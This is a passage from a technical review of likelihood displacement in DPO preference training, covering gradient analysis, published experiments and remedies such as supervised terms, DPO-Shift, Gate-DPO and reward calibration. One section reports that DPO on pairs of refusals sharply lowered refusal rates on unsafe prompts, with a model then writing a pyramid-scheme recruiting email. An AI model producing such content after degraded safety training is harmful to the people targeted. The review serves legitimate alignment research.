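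The size of the fall does not distinguish these cases, and for long responses it has little direct effect on the output. A model will practically never write a particular response with a log-probability of −100, so a further fall to −150 matters only if similar responses become less likely too.

### Comparing the responses that lose and gain

Suppose every response has a quality score. Responses similar to the chosen one have an average quality of $r_w$ and lose a total probability of $\delta_w$. Responses similar to the rejected one have an average quality of $r_l$ and lose $\delta_l$. If the responses that gain this probability have an average quality of $q$, the average quality of the model's output changes by

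$$(\delta_w + \delta_l)\,q - \delta_w r_w - \delta_l r_l$$

The output therefore gets worse if

$$q < \frac{\delta_w r_w + \delta_l r_l}{\delta_w + \delta_l}$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 8 out of 10 and the rejected response scores 4, and training lowers their probabilities by 0.05 and 0.15. The threshold is then 5, so replacements that average 6 would improve the output even though they are worse than the chosen response. If both responses scored 8, the threshold would be 8, and the same replacements would make the output worse.

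### Refusal training that led to fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues tested displacement in a setting where good and bad responses are easy to tell apart. They used SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests that a model should refuse, and two models that already refused most of them, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They kept 435 of the benchmark's 450 basic prompts and trained on 85% of these, or about 370.

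For each prompt, the model being trained wrote two responses, so the pairs were on-policy. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals always beat non-refusals. If both were the same type, PairRM, a general-purpose reward model, chose between them.

Because the models already refused so often, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined in both responses and asked whether it could help with something else. DPO trained the model to make one refusal more likely relative to the other, although a user would hardly notice the difference between them, and after training the model wrote the email.

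After one pass through the data with $\beta$ at 0.1, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. Rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. No pair in the data ranked a non-refusal above a refusal, so the drop cannot come from the trade-off that safety training sometimes makes between refusals and helpfulness.

Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases. The pairs with two refusals give clearer evidence of harmful displacement, because every chosen response in them was a refusal. In the other pairs, DPO trained the model toward responses that complied with the request, which could have lowered the refusal rate without any displacement.

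Training was short, at about 12 updates per pass with 32 pairs per batch, but the learning rate was high. Razin and colleagues chose the largest rate that still lowered the training loss, which was 50 times the rate they used to test the CHES score on general preference data. A smaller rate might have done less damage.

### Three ways to prevent the drop

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first added a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen response to the DPO loss. The second replaced the pairs with "gold" pairs, in which human raters had labelled one response as a refusal and the other as a non-refusal. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The responses in these pairs should interfere least with each other.

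| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose by more than with the supervised term |

In the filtered runs, the chosen responses still became much less likely, yet the models refused more often. Most of the probability lost by the chosen refusals presumably went to other refusals. The supervised term made the chosen responses more likely but raised the refusal rate by less. A higher chosen likelihood was therefore neither necessary for safer output nor the best guide to it.

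Filtering also reduced the amount of training. Five percent of the data is about 18 pairs, enough for only one update at the stated batch size. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. None of the runs used a random 5% of the pairs, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from choosing the right pairs and how much from training less. However, less training does not easily explain why refusals became more common.

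The gold pairs differed from the original ones in more than pairing a refusal with a non-refusal. Their responses also came from many different models, and training on them used a learning rate a fifth as large. The comparison with the supervised term was fairer, because Razin and colleagues gave that term the weight that produced the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

### Losing correct answers in reasoning tasks

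In mathematics, the chosen response is usually a correct solution, so lowering its probability seems more likely to hurt. But a model can solve the same problem in many ways, and the loss is harmless if the probability moves to other correct solutions. If correct answers score 1 and incorrect ones 0, the threshold from the earlier formula is the share of the lost probability that came from correct solutions. Accuracy drops if a smaller share of the gained probability goes to correct solutions.

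Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested DPO with and without a supervised term on Llama-2-70B-Chat. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they had the model write 30 solutions to each problem, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They did the same with ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (harder competition problems). The table gives test accuracy after one round of training.

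| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

The supervised term helped on all three tasks, but the most direct evidence of harm comes from running DPO after supervised fine-tuning, which lowered GSM8K accuracy from 65.2% to 60.3%. The chosen solutions also lost the most probability in this setting.

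The other results show that a fall in the chosen likelihood does not always lower accuracy, and that accuracy can drop without one. DPO without earlier fine-tuning raised GSM8K accuracy by 6 points while the chosen likelihood fell. On MATH, running DPO after fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 6 points, although the chosen likelihood rose slightly under DPO on this task. Besides preventing displacement, the supervised term trains the model directly on correct solutions.

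The supervised term is still common advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for reasoning, arguing that DPO can teach a model to recognise good solutions without teaching it to write them. The guide suggests this happens when the chosen solution is very different from what the model would write. That difference cannot be the main reason for the results of Pang and colleagues, since their model had written nearly all the chosen solutions itself. They are also more cautious than the guide, saying it is unclear whether the term is necessary for pairs from other sources.

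By contrast, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding the supervised term lowered accuracy on mathematics. Its models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and solved problems over several turns using a Python interpreter. They had already been fine-tuned on 510,000 worked solutions before preference training, so they may have had little left to learn from more supervised training.

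### Better output with a lower chosen likelihood

For general instruction following, DPO often improves the output while making the chosen responses less likely. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. They trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and scored its output with a separate reward model in place of human judges. DPO improved the reward more, even though it lowered the likelihood of both the chosen and rejected responses while supervised fine-tuning raised both.

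DPO also did better when Tajwar and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, but there the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They think this happened because UltraFeedback pairs responses from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which makes the responses easier to tell apart. The larger model may also have helped, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

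Their experiments with artificial rewards show why lowering the likelihood of responses can be useful. In one, shorter responses received a higher reward, so the chosen response was the shorter of two samples. The best responses were therefore much shorter than most of the chosen ones. DPO produced shorter responses than supervised fine-tuning, which mostly imitates the chosen examples. When the reward instead favored the average length in the data, which the model already produced often, the two methods did about equally well.

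In a task like the first one, a falling chosen likelihood can be a sign of progress. If the chosen response has 150 tokens and the rejected one 250, a model that learns to write 50-token responses will make both less likely. But the pair only shows that 150 tokens is better than 250, so training might equally move the model to responses too short to be useful. Tajwar and colleagues note that DPO can shift probability to responses outside the data, and that these may be good or bad.

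The benefit also has limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters trained with DPO or either of two related losses. The training objective kept improving but the output got worse.

### The best likelihood is often in the middle

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) directly compared chosen likelihood with output quality in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs. They tried six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities once it reaches a fixed size.

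During training, the study measured the average log-probability per token of the chosen responses in held-out pairs. The models also answered 433 new prompts, and a reward model compared their answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other competitors. The best results often came when the chosen responses had intermediate likelihoods. Making the chosen responses as likely as possible and the rejected ones as unlikely as possible did not give the best output. When results against GPT-3.5-Turbo were plotted against likelihood, a quadratic curve had a typical error about a quarter smaller than a straight line's, for both model sizes.

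These results are correlations. The loss settings and the length of training affect both likelihood and quality, so the curve does not prove that changing the likelihood alone would change the quality. Shi and colleagues also tested adding a supervised term to DPO at four weights. Where the term barely changed the likelihood, it barely changed output quality. This fits their view that the term works by controlling the likelihood, and that too large a weight can push the likelihood too high.

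The best chosen likelihood also depended on the task. On the factual questions in NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, answers were more accurate when the chosen likelihood was higher. On the open-ended prompts, models with a lower chosen likelihood gave more varied answers, which helped up to a point. Factual questions usually have one right answer, so moving probability to alternatives helps less.

Shi and colleagues looked for signs that the likelihood had fallen too far. One was the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when their probabilities are similar and low when one token dominates. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy rose and then fell, and it often started falling at about the time output quality peaked. The squeezing effect would produce such a fall. With the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten tokens fell, so the model chose unlikely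 tokens more often. This can lead to mistakes such as switching languages in the middle of an answer. Developers can monitor the entropy and the total probability during training to look for these problems, which the chosen log-probability alone does not show.

### When a rejected response becomes more likely

The opposite failure is a rise in the rejected response's likelihood. Suppose that for an unsafe request, a model refuses 20% of the time, gives harmful instructions 5% of the time, and otherwise gives a vague answer. After training, it refuses 60% of the time, gives harmful instructions 10% of the time, and otherwise still gives a vague answer. Refusals were four times as likely as harmful instructions and are now six times as likely. This lowers the DPO loss, even though the model gives harmful instructions twice as often.

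In Yuan and colleagues' Mistral run on Reddit summaries, the rejected responses became more likely, but a slightly worse summary is not dangerous. A pair's own update can make its rejected response more likely only if the chosen gradient is longer than the rejected one. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, suggest ruling that out as a safeguard, but argue that violating this condition need not hurt performance as long as the margin keeps growing. That is not reassuring for unsafe responses, since the margin also grows in the example above.

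Supervised fine-tuning provides some indirect evidence. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned only on correct solutions, incorrect solutions became almost as likely as correct ones. They suggest this is why fine-tuning did less well than DPO with a supervised term. Accuracy still improved over the starting point, though, even as incorrect solutions became more likely.

The refusal experiment comes closest to showing this failure in a safety setting. Compliance became more common even though the labels always ranked it below refusal. But in most of those pairs the rejected response was also a refusal, so the compliant responses that gained probability were outside the pair. None of these studies measured whether a specific unsafe response became more likely after DPO had trained against it. So far, there is much stronger evidence of harm from a falling chosen likelihood than from a rising rejected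 likelihood.

### Conditions that predict harm

Whether a falling chosen likelihood does harm depends most directly on the quality of the chosen response. If that response is only the better of two poor answers, many alternatives are at least as good, and making it less likely may improve the output. If it is a correct solution or a proper refusal, most alternatives are worse. Developers can't tell these cases apart from the preference label alone, so they need another measure of quality, such as a check of the final answer.

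Pairs of similar responses are riskier, partly because their gradients tend to overlap more. Also, if both responses are good in the same way, training against the rejected one can weaken the quality they share. In the SORRY-Bench data, pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each.

When the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, the probability they lose often goes to answers that were already likely. Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for the product of 11 and 12 and sampled 500 responses. They used five correct responses as the chosen ones and five incorrect ones as the rejected ones, leaving out the model's most likely response. DPO made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted response more likely. If a model's most likely answer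 is wrong, training can make it even more likely when no pair contains it.

The refusal experiment qualifies this rule. Refusing was by far the most common response before training, so if probability simply moved to the likeliest kind of answer, the model would have refused more. But most of the rejected responses were also refusals, and pushing them down made the model less likely to refuse. Its next most likely behaviour was to comply. Before training, it is therefore better to ask what the model would write if it could not write anything similar to the chosen or rejected response.

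How developers build their pairs affects all of these conditions. Pang and colleagues paired only correct answers with incorrect ones and skipped any question the model never answered incorrectly. As the model improved on ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. Razin and colleagues instead used a reward model to rank two responses of the same type, which kept every prompt but filled the dataset with pairs of refusals. As a model improves, both of its samples will more often be good, so this problem is likely to grow as developers repeat preference training on the same prompts.

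## Losses and training choices that change the balance

Developers who want to keep the chosen response likely can change the loss, the optimiser or the preference pairs. A new loss changes the chosen weight $d_w$ and the rejected weight $d_l$. Their ratio determines whether a small step raises both likelihoods, lowers both, or raises the chosen one and lowers the rejected one.

### The weights in seven losses

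The table gives the weights that Chen and colleagues derive for seven losses, next to what Yuan and colleagues observed when they trained Mistral 7B on the TL;DR summaries.

| Loss | Chosen weight $d_w$ | Rejected weight $d_l$ | Likelihoods on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta(a_w - a_l))$ | The same | Plot and text disagree |
| IPO | $2(\lambda - (a_w - a_l))$ | The same | Both averages fell |
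| SimPO | $(\beta/n_w)\,\sigma(\gamma - M)$ | $(\beta/n_l)\,\sigma(\gamma - M)$ | Both averages fell |
| CPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) + \lambda$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ | Chosen rose |
| SLiC-HF | $1 + \lambda$ while $\Delta < \delta$, then $\lambda$ | 1 while $\Delta < \delta$, then 0 | Chosen rose |
| KTO (simplified) | $\lambda_w\,\sigma'(a_w)$ | $\lambda_l\,\sigma'(a_l)$ | No direction given |
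| DIL-BCE | $\sigma(-a_w)$ | $\sigma(a_l)$ | Not tested |

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the log-ratios of the two responses to the reference model, and $\Delta$ is the gap between their log-probabilities.
- $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the two responses.
- $M$ is $\beta$ times the gap between the average log-probabilities per token.
- $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 at zero and shrinks on both sides.
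- $\beta$, $\gamma$, $\delta$ and the various $\lambda$s are constants that developers choose.

Like DPO, IPO gives the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses the same weight, but this weight falls to zero when the gap between their log-ratios reaches $\lambda$, which is usually $1/(2\beta)$, or 5 at $\beta = 0.1$. Beyond that, the weight turns negative and training narrows the gap.

KTO and DIL-BCE both treat the chosen and rejected responses separately, but they behave very differently when both log-ratios fall. If both have dropped to −5, DIL-BCE gives the chosen response a weight of 0.993 and the rejected one 0.007, so it pushes hard to restore the chosen response's likelihood. The simplified KTO gives each response a weight of 0.007 times its constant, so it hardly pushes either likelihood. The full version of KTO multiplies the log-ratios by $\beta$, so the push fades only after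 they have fallen further.

A loss outside the table produced the clearest separation on TL;DR. Self-play preference optimization, or SPPO, pulls the chosen log-probability towards a large positive number, $1/\beta$, and the rejected one towards $-1/\beta$. Yuan and colleagues found that the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The ratio of its weights is

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{1/\beta - \log \pi_w}{1/\beta + \log \pi_l}$$

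If $1/\beta$ is 1,000 and both log-probabilities are −50, the ratio of the chosen gradient's weight to the rejected gradient's is only 1.11, but that can be enough to raise the chosen likelihood while lowering the rejected one. For example, if the gradients have a cosine of 0.85 and the rejected gradient is 20% longer, this happens for ratios between 1.02 and 1.41, so DPO's ratio of 1 is slightly too low.

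These results describe trends over whole runs. Under every loss that Yuan and colleagues plotted, the two likelihoods rose together at some steps and fell together at others. The experiment measured only likelihoods, so it does not show which loss gave the best summaries.

### Raising the chosen weight

The simplest remedy is to add a supervised term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. This increases the chosen weight by $\lambda$ and leaves the formula for the rejected weight unchanged. Since DPO's weights shrink as the margin grows, the supervised term gradually makes up more of the chosen weight. The table shows this for $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$.

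| Margin in implicit reward | Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.012 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.0007 | 76 |

A high ratio protects the chosen response, but it can also make the rejected response more likely. This happens above the disentanglement band, the range of ratios in which the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. There, raising the chosen response's likelihood raises the rejected one's by more than the downward push can cancel. If the gradients have equal length, the cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 measured on TL;DR put the band's upper limit between 1.11 and 1.25. The supervised term described above pushes the ratio past this limit from the first step.

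The same $\lambda$ has a much weaker effect if developers average the supervised term over tokens instead of summing it. For a 200-token response, a coefficient of 1 on the average adds only 0.005 to the chosen weight. Coefficients from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing whether each paper uses the sum or the average.

SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) also includes a supervised term. Once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected response's by $\delta$, the weight on the rejected response drops to zero and only supervised training on the chosen response remains. Any positive overlap between the two responses' gradients then makes the rejected response more likely.

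The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues and the reasoning experiments by Pang and colleagues showed that a supervised term can raise the likelihood of chosen responses and improve the output. A rise in the likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses did not necessarily hurt performance. CPO often raised both on Pythia-2.8B, but in tests by Chen and colleagues it averaged 29.17 on benchmarks, compared with 26.91 for DPO.

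DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. In the notation of Yuan and colleagues, it replaces DPO's margin with

$$M_+ = \beta(a_w - a_l) - \lambda \max(0, -a_w)$$

When $a_w$ is positive, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO. When $a_w$ is negative, the chosen weight becomes $(\beta + \lambda)\,\sigma(-M_+)$ and the rejected weight becomes $\beta\,\sigma(-M_+)$, so the ratio of chosen to rejected weight jumps from 1 to $1 + \lambda/\beta$.

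Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the log-ratios are −4 for the chosen response and −24 for the rejected one. DPO has a margin of 2 and gives both gradients a weight of 0.012. The penalty in DPO-Positive reduces the margin to zero, which raises the weight to 0.30 for the chosen gradient and 0.05 for the rejected one. These weights are about 25 times and 4 times as large as under DPO.

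DPO-Positive is less likely than a permanent supervised term to keep raising the likelihood of the rejected response, because its penalty switches off once the chosen response recovers its original likelihood. On TL;DR, DPO-Positive consistently raised the likelihood of the chosen response, but Yuan and colleagues did not test whether it improved the output.

### Lowering the rejected weight

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. The margin inside the loss becomes $\beta(a_w - f a_l)$, and the ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected response's weight becomes $1/f$. This ratio is 2 when $f$ is 0.5 and about 1.05 when $f$ is 0.95.

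The first-order equations show the cost. At the first step, when all log-ratios are zero, DPO and DPO-Shift share the same multiplier $C$. Compared with DPO, the new loss changes the chosen log-probability and the gap by

$$C(1-f)\,\langle g_w, g_l \rangle \qquad \text{and} \qquad C(1-f)\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

If the gradients overlap positively, the chosen response has a higher likelihood than under DPO. Whenever DPO would have lowered the rejected response's likelihood, the second expression is negative and the gap between the two responses grows more slowly. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off between the chosen response's likelihood and a smoothed measure of accuracy.

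They also checked the signs on UltraFeedback test pairs, using a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The inner product of the gradients was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, so reducing the rejected weight would help the chosen response in most cases. The second expression was negative for 81.7%, so DPO's own update would have made the rejected response more likely in up to 18.3% of the pairs.

The factor $f$ also makes the loss depend on whether both likelihoods rise or fall together. Adding the same amount $k$ to both log-ratios leaves DPO's margin unchanged but changes DPO-Shift's margin by $\beta(1-f)k$. Raising both log-ratios equally therefore reduces the loss when $f$ is below 1. When $f$ is above 1, lowering both reduces it, and a log-probability can fall without limit. This may be why Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text when Yang and colleagues tried a factor of 1.05.

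A factor slightly below 1 had a large effect in the other direction. With $f = 0.95$, the model's perplexity on the chosen responses in the test set was 4.475, compared with 18.996 after DPO. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so the typical token in a chosen response was about four times as likely as after DPO. Smaller factors made the chosen responses even more likely, but the model ranked fewer pairs correctly.

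Better likelihoods did not reliably lead to better answers. Yang and colleagues tried ten fixed factors and six schedules that changed the factor during training. GPT-4o graded the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Seven of the 16 settings scored higher than DPO on Llama 3 8B, and three did on Qwen 2 7B.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
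| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| $f = 0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |

Training with the factor of 0.95, which had greatly improved perplexity, scored slightly below DPO on Llama and level with it on Qwen. Yang and colleagues report more consistent wins in a separate comparison, but its judge model also saw the dataset's reference answer and considered how close each response came to it. This favors a method that makes such answers more likely.

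A fixed factor weakens the push against every rejected response equally. Gate-DPO, the method that *Gradient-Gated DPO* proposes, weakens it most for responses that are already improbable, where squeezing is worst. For each rejected response, it computes a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s - \tau)\big)$$

and replaces $a_l$ with $g a_l$ in the margin. In one version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With the default settings of $\alpha = 50$ and $\tau = 0.10$, the gate is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.20, 0.50 when it is 0.10, and 0.08 when it is 0.05. A second version uses the probability at the tenth percentile of the response's tokens, with $\tau = 0.005$. That gate never drops below 0.44.

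The gate also keeps DPO's weight from shrinking so quickly. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the chosen log-ratio is 0, the rejected log-ratio is −40, and the gate is 0.1. DPO has a margin of 4 and a weight of 0.0018 on each response. Gate-DPO has a margin of 0.4, a chosen weight of 0.040 and a rejected weight of 0.0040. Here Gate-DPO pushes the rejected response down harder than DPO does, but it pushes the chosen response up ten times harder than it pushes the rejected one down.

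*Gradient-Gated DPO* compared several methods on Pythia-410M and HH-RLHF. One of them, Cal-DPO, adds terms that pull each log-ratio towards a fixed target. The table gives the changes in log-probability on held-out data.

| Method | Chosen responses | Gap between chosen and rejected | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | +14.45 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | +14.81 | −25.07 |
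| IPO | −0.95 | +8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | +7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, whole response | +1.17 | +8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | +1.30 | +8.90 | −3.86 |

Gate-DPO stopped the fall in the chosen likelihood and largely protected unrelated responses, but it produced a smaller gap. IPO reached the same gap as one of the gated runs with only a small fall, although its two weights are equal. Much of DPO's damage may therefore come from continuing to train after the pairs are well separated. DPO-Shift barely helped here, whereas Yang and colleagues found that it greatly improved perplexity with other models.

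The chosen likelihood rose under Gate-DPO in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But strong gating can let the rejected likelihood rise too, as the condition for a high weight ratio predicts. In LLaMA-7B, the rejected log-probability rose by 0.08 in one gated run and by 2.17 in another that followed extra fine-tuning.

The evidence on output quality is more limited. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers from gated and ungated models, and the gated models won more often in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. But the comparisons used the same 30 prompts, so they are far from independent.

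### Matching the weights to the gradients

The best ratio depends on the gradients, which differ between pairs and change during training. Reward calibration, a method from Chen and colleagues, measures them as training goes on and adjusts the weights to suit. It aims for the centre of the disentanglement band. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the two log-probabilities, and from them the loss's own weights and their ratio $r = d_w/d_l$.
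2. Estimate the lengths of the two gradients from the output layer or the last adapter layers, and calculate the target ratio $r^* = \|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$.
3. Smooth the logarithms of both ratios with a moving average over recent steps, because the values for single pairs are noisy.
4. Multiply the chosen gradient by $\sqrt{r^*/r}$ and divide the rejected gradient by the same number. Limit the correction so that the new ratio stays within the current band.
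5. Update the parameters. The value of the loss is the same as before, and only the gradients have changed.

In the earlier example, the chosen and rejected gradients had squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, so DPO lowers the chosen log-probability by 1 unit and the rejected one by 4. The target ratio is 1.5, so full calibration changes the chosen weight from 1 to 1.22 and the rejected weight from 1 to 0.82. The chosen log-probability then rises by 0.82 and the rejected one falls by 1.22, but the gap between them grows by 2.04 units, less than the 3 under DPO.

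Yuan and colleagues had already suggested the same ratio. Their normalized preference optimization divides each gradient by its norm before subtracting one from the other. Reward calibration reduces the computation this requires by using only part of the network. It added about 3% to the training time on Mistral-7B, and about 18% on Pythia-410M with all parameters trainable.

The likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses separated more often with calibration, across several losses and model sizes. Adding calibration to DPO had widely varying effects on average benchmark scores.

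| Model | DPO | DPO with reward calibration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 26.91 | 28.77 | +1.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.26 | 36.44 | +12.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.80 | 45.28 | +0.48 |

The gain on Mistral-7B looks large because the uncalibrated run had collapsed. A baseline that appears to be the model before DPO scored 36.13, so calibration mostly prevented a drop in score. After a second pass through the data, the collapse was gone even without calibration, and the two versions scored 36.84 and 36.93.

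On three benchmarks, the collapsed DPO run had exactly the same scores as a collapsed run with a different loss, DDRO, and two of those scores were close to chance. Yet the DPO model still solved 37.6% of the GSM8K word problems, about as many as the calibrated model. This pattern is odd, and a fault in the evaluation could have caused part of the difference. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gain of 0.48 is small compared with the standard errors on the individual tests.

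Open-ended answers provide better evidence. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, Pythia-2.8B trained with calibrated DPO won 70.6% of comparisons with the baseline, adjusted for length. Calibration made little difference to DIL-BCE, which already separated the likelihoods. The calibrated version won 51.4%.

Better separation did not always mean better benchmark scores. On Pythia-2.8B, DDRO failed to separate the likelihoods but had the highest average score of all the losses, at 29.63. Calibration lowered that average to 28.28.

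### Comparing averages or selected tokens

SimPO (simple preference optimization) compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and uses no reference model. The ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected response's weight is $n_l/n_w$, so a rejected response twice as long as the chosen one gets half the weight. This counteracts the fact that longer responses tend to have larger gradients.

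If every token added an equally long gradient in the same direction, the length of a response's gradient would be proportional to its number of tokens, and SimPO's ratio would equal the target of reward calibration. If the token gradients were unrelated, the length would grow only with the square root of the number of tokens, and SimPO could overcorrect. In that case, with 100 chosen and 225 rejected tokens, SimPO's ratio is 2.25 but the target is 1.5. If the cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients is 0.8, the chosen likelihood rises and the rejected one falls only for ratios between 1.20 and 1.88, so SimPO would raise both.

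SimPO lowered the average log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses on TL;DR, as did IPO in a common implementation that also averages over tokens. Yuan and colleagues expect length normalisation to help mainly when the two responses differ greatly in length. It cannot solve the problem for pairs of equal length, because the ratio is still 1.

SimPO's benchmark results against DPO are mixed. In tests by Chen and colleagues, SimPO scored 26.54 on Pythia-2.8B, slightly below DPO, and 45.52 on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly above it. *GAW-PO* reports scores on Olmo 3 of 40.63 for SimPO and 41.02 for DPO.

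Other methods compare only some of the tokens. In "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", only the first word determines which response is preferred, and the shared word causes most of the overlap between the gradients. Sparse preference optimization, also proposed by Yuan and colleagues, learns a mask that controls which tokens count towards the margin, and adds a penalty for each token it keeps. Ideally, the mask would keep only "Positive" and "Negative", and the pair would behave like the single-token pairs in which the chosen response became more likely. But training selects whichever tokens widen the margin, which may not be the ones that made people prefer the response. The main text includes no experiments on this method, so its effect on likelihoods and output is unknown.

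*GAW-PO* keeps all the rejected tokens but reduces the penalty on those whose gradients overlap most with the chosen gradients. To score a rejected token, it takes the inner product of the token's gradient with the paired chosen gradient and with the average chosen gradient, and uses the larger of the two. It then divides the score by the largest absolute score in the response, which gives a number $u$ between −1 and 1, and weights the token by $\sigma(-u)$.

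This formula redistributes the push against the rejected response and also roughly halves its total. Because $u$ cannot go below −1, no weight can exceed 0.73, and the average weight was 0.489. A control run separated the two effects by giving every rejected token a weight of 0.489, which is the same as DPO-Shift with that factor. The results below are for $\beta = 0.002$, where ordinary DPO had collapsed.

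| Weights on rejected tokens | Average over 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| Based on gradients | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| All equal to 0.489 | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 |

A weaker penalty alone prevented most of the collapse. Choosing the right tokens to penalize added about two points on average and far more on coding, where a wrong program can share many lines with a correct one.

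The advantage at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1 is less certain. In the main comparison, the method led DPO by 0.97 points, but its learning rate was five times as high. When both used the higher rate, they performed similarly at large values of $\beta$. The experiments show an effect on output quality, mainly under aggressive training, but did not measure changes in the chosen likelihood. Computing the token weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, though developers can reuse the weights for later runs on the same data.

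### Changing the optimiser

Sharpness-aware minimization keeps the loss but changes where the optimiser computes its gradient. The optimiser takes a small temporary step that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, then returns to the starting point and applies that gradient. Luo and colleagues showed that squeezing grows fastest along directions of high curvature. They apply the temporary step only at the output layer, which adds little computation.

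The earlier example of "The sky is green" shows why this can help. In a context that occurs only in the rejected response, the temporary step makes "green" more likely and "blue" less likely. When the optimiser then computes the update, "blue" has a smaller probability, so its logit increases less. The table compares the two updates for a deliberately large temporary step, equal to the gradient of the log-probability of "green".

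| Token | Probability | Change in log-probability, ordinary step | Change in log-probability, sharpness-aware step |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.70 | +0.17c | +0.11c |
| clear | 0.20 | −0.33c | −0.18c |
| grey | 0.09 | −0.44c | −0.31c |
| green (rejected) | 0.01 | −1.52c | −1.40c |

The gain for "blue" shrinks by about a third and the loss for "clear" by almost half, while "green" falls nearly as much as before. The optimiser thus weakens squeezing but keeps most of the push against the rejected token. Luo and colleagues support this with an analysis of small steps and also report better results from DPO. The method does not directly control the ratio of the chosen and rejected weights, so it supplements the other remedies but does not replace them.

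### Changing the data

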